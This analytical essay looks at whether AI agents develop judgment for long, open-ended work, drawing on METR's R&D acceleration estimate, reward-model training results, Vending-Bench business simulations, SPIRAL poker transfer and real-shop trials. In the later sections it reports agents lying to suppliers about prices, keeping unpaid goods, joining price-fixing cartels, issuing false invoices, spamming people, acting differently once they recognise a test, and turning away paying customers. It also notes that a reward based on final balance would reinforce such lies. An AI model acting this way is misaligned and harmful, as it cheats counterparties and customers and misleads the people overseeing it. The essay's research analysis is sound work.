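An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time, but it saves much less when its work is hard to judge. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes explaining a three-hour task and judging the result, then does the task themselves if the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, the average time is 20 + 0.54 × 180, or 117 minutes, instead of 180. At March's rate of 23%, it would be 159 minutes. But if the result is hard to judge, and explaining and judging take 90 minutes, the average at 46% is 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

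At Anthropic, the saving appears to be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the investigation that found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for that to happen. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If algorithms used to contribute a and computing power c, and total progress doubles while c stays the same, then algorithms now contribute

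2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

which is 2 + c/a times as much as before. Cotra puts this at roughly 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a c between half of a and equal to it, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour, and labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times. Such self-reports are not very reliable, and an early-2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers found a median of only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work, with reasons to doubt even that. However, Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models.

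Slow human judgment can limit the gain from agents. If choosing what to work on used to take a share j of researchers' time and still takes as long as it did, the gain can't exceed 1/j, however fast everything else becomes. If choosing took 20% of their time, the limit would be 5. A tenfold gain would require that it took less than 10%, unless agents have sped up choosing too. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no such bottleneck, but in its September post OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

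Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR's conclusion is right, AI can greatly speed up a long, open-ended project while people choose the direction. AI research is also a favourable case because researchers can often score a change to a training method within days, whereas a shop has no equivalent test for a new location.

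### Rubrics, judges and reward models

Developers can train models on work without an answer key if they can find another source of reward. One is a rubric, as in OpenAI's training of deep research. An expert or a model writes the rubric for each task, and a second model, called a judge, decides which criteria the response meets. The reward is then

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

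where cᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

A rubric for a plan to open a second shop might give 3 points for a realistic estimate of costs, 3 for explaining where the customers will come from, 2 for stating what result would lead the owner to close the shop, and 1 for fitting on two pages. A plan that meets only the cost and length criteria earns 4 of 9 points, or 0.44. This is like partial credit for passing some software tests, except that a model decides whether the plan meets each criterion. The model may give full marks to a plan that relies on customers from nearby offices even when it has no information about whether those offices exist.

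A reward model avoids the list. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer, then train a network to give each response a score r that predicts those choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores as rewards. People can often recognise a better answer without being able to say what makes it better, and a reward model can learn from those choices too.

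Random mistakes by either kind of grader matter less than systematic ones. A judge that picks the better of two plans 70% of the time supplies about 0.12 bits per comparison instead of 1, so training needs roughly eight times as many comparisons, but it still moves in the right direction. If the judge consistently prefers confident plans, however, more training makes the plans more confident. This is why DeepSeek used learned graders only for the last part of its training.

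### Conversation and mathematics under the same training

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reward matters. They trained copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended requests from chat users. The reward came either from checking the final answer against a key or from a reward model without access to the key. The chat requests had no key, so only the reward model could score them.

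The first three columns of scores in the table below are for a set of mathematics problems, the AIME, and a programming test. The last two are for open-ended conversation and show how often another language model preferred the trained model's response to one from a reference model. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. All scores are in per cent.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
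|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer key | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
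| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and programming scores hardly depended on which prompts or reward were used in training. Training on chat requests without an answer key improved MATH500 almost as much as training on mathematics did. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Better formatting doesn't explain the improvement, because only 1.8% of the original model's responses had sound reasoning in the wrong format. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on. Training with the answer key still gave slightly better results on the AIME, the hardest of these tests.

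Conversational performance depended on both the prompts and the reward. Training on mathematics with an answer key and no reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from chat training. Yin and colleagues report these results but conclude that conversational gains require a reward model. The original model had only been pretrained, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer questions in general.

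The better-supported finding is that the gains from checkable questions level off. Another model, trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many web questions, with an answer key, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, no better than the models trained on 5,000 checkable prompts. Adding more chat prompts, by contrast, kept raising the conversation scores.

Changing the reward alone didn't help much either. On mathematics prompts, replacing the answer key with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.7 on web questions. A reward model has little basis for preferring one correct solution to an equation over another, but explanations of inflation can differ in many ways that matter to a reader. To train better judgment, a developer therefore needs tasks where answers can show it and a grader that can recognise it.

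A language model graded the conversation tests, so the model trained on chat may have scored well partly by learning what language models rate highly. Yin and colleagues checked for this by controlling for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, and the chat model still scored 77.0%, against 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics. Length and formatting therefore don't fully explain the lead, but the two graders could share subtler biases, such as scoring confident answers higher.

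The longest responses in training were also only about 3,000 tokens, and the reward model scored each one immediately. So the experiment shows that a reward for hard-to-specify qualities can work when people can judge an answer by reading it. A reward model could grade a business plan just as quickly, but it would be predicting whether people like the plan, and investors can still lose money on a plan they like.

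### Missing reward, missing context or a poor request

An agent may do badly at open-ended work because its training never rewarded good judgment. It may instead lack facts that an experienced colleague would know, or the request may leave out what the person wants. Even an agent with excellent judgment could fail for either of the last two reasons, so those failures are weak evidence about transfer from checkable tasks.

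Rating arguments comes closest to isolating judgment, because the model reads the same text as the experts and the question is clear. Experts bring background knowledge, but models have read a great deal of philosophy. If models still rate arguments worse than people do, a plausible reason is that they haven't practiced such ratings with good feedback. The gains from chat training suggest that the right reward could help.

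Designing an evaluation for METR is a less clear case. Whether a design is useful depends on what METR already has, what it can afford and which risks worry it most. An outside expert given only the same prompt might also produce designs that METR had no use for. Missing context could also explain much of the trouble with inference code, since the reasons behind a large system are often in old conversations and in the memories of the people who built it. If so, giving an agent access to those conversations should help it without further training.

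Poor requests probably account for some of the failures at OpenAI, especially on short tasks. The intervention rate can't show how many, because people may step in to supply a missing fact, explain what the request meant or correct a bad decision. In Mythos 5's trouble with nuanced instructions, by contrast, the request contained the information and the model misread it.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same request to agents and to skilled people from outside the company. Both groups would then get the relevant documents, and after that a clear statement of the goal. If the agents catch up once they have the documents, they lacked context. If both groups do badly until they are told the goal, the request was unclear. If the agents still trail after getting both the documents and the goal, they are worse at the judgment itself, and developers could then test whether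 rewarding that judgment closes the gap.

Good workers deal with missing facts and vague requests themselves. A capable manager told only to make a shop do better would ask whether the owner wants more profit this year or a business to leave to the children, and would look at the accounts before changing anything. Training could reward an agent for asking, but competition problems leave nothing out, so practice on them gives the agent no reason to learn when to ask.

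## Strategy in simulated businesses and games

A simulation can run a year of business in a few hours and end with a bank balance, so researchers can score a strategy without a judge or a rubric. They can also roughly test the prediction that newer models will run a business better than older ones, even without practice running one.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for products, emails wholesalers and places orders, which take a few days to arrive. It then tells a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent can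 also skip to the next morning, when it learns what sold.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

The customers are a formula. For each product, a language model chooses a normal level of daily sales, a reference price and a price elasticity e, which is negative. Daily sales are then roughly

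base sales × (1 + e × (price − reference price) / reference price)

with adjustments for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, plus some random noise. Suppose a can of soda has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, sales fall by 30% to 7 a day. If each can costs the agent $1, its daily profit is $10 at the lower price and $9.80 at the higher one.

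An agent running a simulated vending machine can learn a good price by trying a few and watching sales for several days, so pricing is a short task repeated many times. Most of the long-run difficulty is in keeping the machine stocked for months and choosing suppliers, since a bad supplier reduces profits until the agent replaces it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first tests, averaging $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and GPT-4o ended with $335, less than it started with. One person given the same instructions finished with $844 after five hours of work. This result is a poor measure of human skill because the person got through only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs averaged more than 100.

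Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's average daily sales and found that sales rose at weekends. In its shortest run, it sent the sub-agent to stock products that hadn't arrived yet, wrongly concluded that the business had failed, and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI. Other runs failed because the agent lost track of an order or waited for days without restocking.

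Each step in this work is easy, so the failures look like the drop in accuracy over long tasks that Sinha and colleagues measured. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which counts against a simple memory limit as the cause. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments*, a summary of Andon Labs' experience, reports that breakdowns were worse before developers trained models specifically for long contexts.

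### From hundreds of dollars to thousands

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than its predecessor and lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. However, the agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

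The table shows each model's average final balance over five or six runs. Some of the figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and those for Gemini and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Line of models | Average final balance, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
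| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |
| GPT Sol | 5.6: $9,619; 6: $14,428 |
| GPT Astra | 6: $15,515 |
| Gemini Carbon | 4: $16,484 |

The benchmark's designers estimate that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or about $63,000. The best model ends the year with about a quarter of that amount.

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive record balances and finds that the record rose by $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95. But records can only go up, and the line leaves out every new model that did worse than an older one, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

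That decline could be luck, because Opus 5's score has a margin of ±$2,094 on the leaderboard. Luck is much less likely to explain the gap of almost $5,900 between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Overpaying without noticing

Leading models have largely stopped losing track of their task. Andon Labs reports that the best agents use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, whereas agents in the first benchmark tended to stop making sales long before a run ended.

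Bargaining still separates good agents from mediocre ones. The best agents get low prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it had trouble keeping track of earlier events.

If a can sells for $2.50, paying $1.40 for it instead of $1.00 cuts the profit by 27%, from $1.50 to $1.10. The agent still makes money on every can, so nothing looks wrong, and it gets no message about a discount that another supplier would have given. It has to think to ask, and a habit of checking its work helps only if it checks whether it could get a better price.

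This fits Surge AI's experiments, which showed that training clearly improved how agents finished work but gave little evidence about how they chose goals. Agents can now carry out a vending plan for a year, but earning most of the money they miss seems to depend on finding a better plan.

### Whether short-task skills explain the gains

Scores in the simulation rose along with scores on shorter tasks. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the time horizon more than tripled and the vending balance almost doubled. The two measures need not grow at the same rate, because a single vending machine has a limited number of customers.

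This agrees with the view that long-run competence develops from short skills, but it would be good evidence only if the models had never trained on anything similar. Developers rarely disclose which environments they use, and a simulated year of running a vending business is cheap enough to train on. Andon Labs puts the cost of one run at $104 for GPT-6 Sol. At that price, 24,576 runs, the number of attempts in Alibaba's software training, would cost about $2.6 million, which is small for a company considering spending a billion dollars on environments.

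Models can also recognise the test. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a level of base sales, which should have helped it set prices. But it also treated the business as a possible exam. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question, and it avoided risks. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Even so, a model may behave quite differently when it recognises a simulation than when it treats the money as real.

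Two models with equal commercial judgment could also earn different amounts because one is more willing to lie. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that it had never paid for. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more than either of them.

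If a developer used the final balance as a training reward, the invented quote would have produced a higher reward than an honest one, so training would make such lies more common. A real supplier might find out and refuse further business, but the simulation ends after a year, so any later damage to the agent's reputation would not affect the final balance.

The Vending-Bench leaderboard also compares finished products, which differ in pretraining, context length and much else, so it can't isolate the effect of training on long-run results. That would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they had such training, with each running a business whose rules neither has seen.

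### Other shops and live opponents

Several newer simulations make memorising one set of rules less useful. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations of different sizes, lists benchmarks built around a supermarket, a shop selling across borders, and up to four online stores that share a warehouse. It notes that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded, so some of these benchmarks also trace gains and losses to particular actions. This would help distinguish an agent that chose a good supplier from one that happened to get strong summer demand.

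Some of these tests are short. *LemonadeBench* (2026) gives a model $1,000 and a lemonade stand to run for 30 days. Each morning, the model can buy supplies and set its prices and opening hours. The paper expresses the belief that the skills involved carry over to many real tasks. But most of these decisions show their results within days, so success is weak evidence that a model can handle a strategy that takes a year to show results.

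Andon Labs also runs a version of Vending-Bench in which agents compete at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and averaged $10,530, 27% less than it earned alone. Grok 4.7 earned 25% less and Opus 5.5 12% less. Part of the drop must come from sharing customers, but the agents also have to deal with rivals' price changes, which can make a price that worked last week fail today.

Opponents also give agents new ways to cheat. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

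### What a model can learn from poker

Games take even fewer resources to run than simulated shops, and a model can learn them through self-play. *SPIRAL* (2025) used games to test whether practicing strategy improves other kinds of reasoning.

One of its games was Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. There is a single round of betting with a bet of one chip, and the higher card wins unless a player folds. Suppose a player with the queen faces a bet. The pot now holds three chips, and it costs one to call. If the chance of winning is p, calling gains

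3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

chips on average compared with folding, so the player should call if the opponent is bluffing more than a quarter of the time.

In Kuhn poker, the player who acts first is at a slight disadvantage, so *SPIRAL* compares each result with the average for the same seat in the same game. If it used one average for both seats, training would reinforce the model's moves in the better seat even when it had played badly.

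A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained only on Kuhn poker, improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. It did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert game records. The paper attributes the transfer to habits useful in both poker and mathematics, such as splitting a problem into cases and calculating expected values.

However, that Qwen model had only been through pretraining, so it still had general answering habits to learn. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 gained only 2.0% on average from the same kind of training. Poker may have taught some mathematics-like reasoning, but much of the first model's larger gain could come from general habits that mathematics practice would also have taught.

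Kuhn poker involves an opponent and hidden information, which competition problems don't, but a hand is also over after two or three actions. The experiment therefore supports transfer between subjects but provides hardly any evidence about long-run planning. Skill at one game doesn't automatically carry over to another environment either. Xi and colleagues found that training in a grid world made an agent worse at shopping.

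A bargaining game might be more useful practice than poker for an agent that overpays its suppliers, and *SPIRAL* included a simple one. But players in that game gain from each deal as soon as they agree, so the agent wouldn't learn whether a cheap supplier is likely to disappear later.

### Real customers

In a simulation with fixed rules, whatever the agent learns early on stays true throughout the run. Vending-Bench, for example, sets each product's price elasticity once and never changes it. Real customers, however, change their behaviour as they learn how the shopkeeper behaves.

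In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* describes a setup much like the simulation's, with web search, notes and control over prices, except that customers could message Claudius on Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that staff used these messages to talk Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Claudius lost money overall and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products.

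Anthropic reports that in a second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. But the company had changed the software as well as the model, for example by adding a system for keeping customer records, so the improvement doesn't show how much better the model itself was at business. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate the shopkeeper and that legal problems remained.

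Agents do much worse when they have to find a business idea and customers themselves than when they run an office shop, which starts with a location, a product category and a crowd of curious employees. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, and one slept for over 40 hours straight.

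Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ran a larger test with stricter rules in late 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
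|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it decided that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributes that decision more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

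Fable 5.2 may have been closer to running a working business than its loss suggests. It took in $698 and turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses run by people typically convert about 4%. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and if its costs had stayed the same, its average loss would have shrunk from $203 to about $14. Neither this calculation nor the ranking includes the cost of running the model.

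Losing money for three days is also normal for a new business, which has to pay for advertising before it has customers. Astra's caution would make sense for an owner who planned to close after 77 hours, but little sense for one with a year ahead. The test therefore shows that these agents can't yet start a profitable business within days, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could build one over a year.
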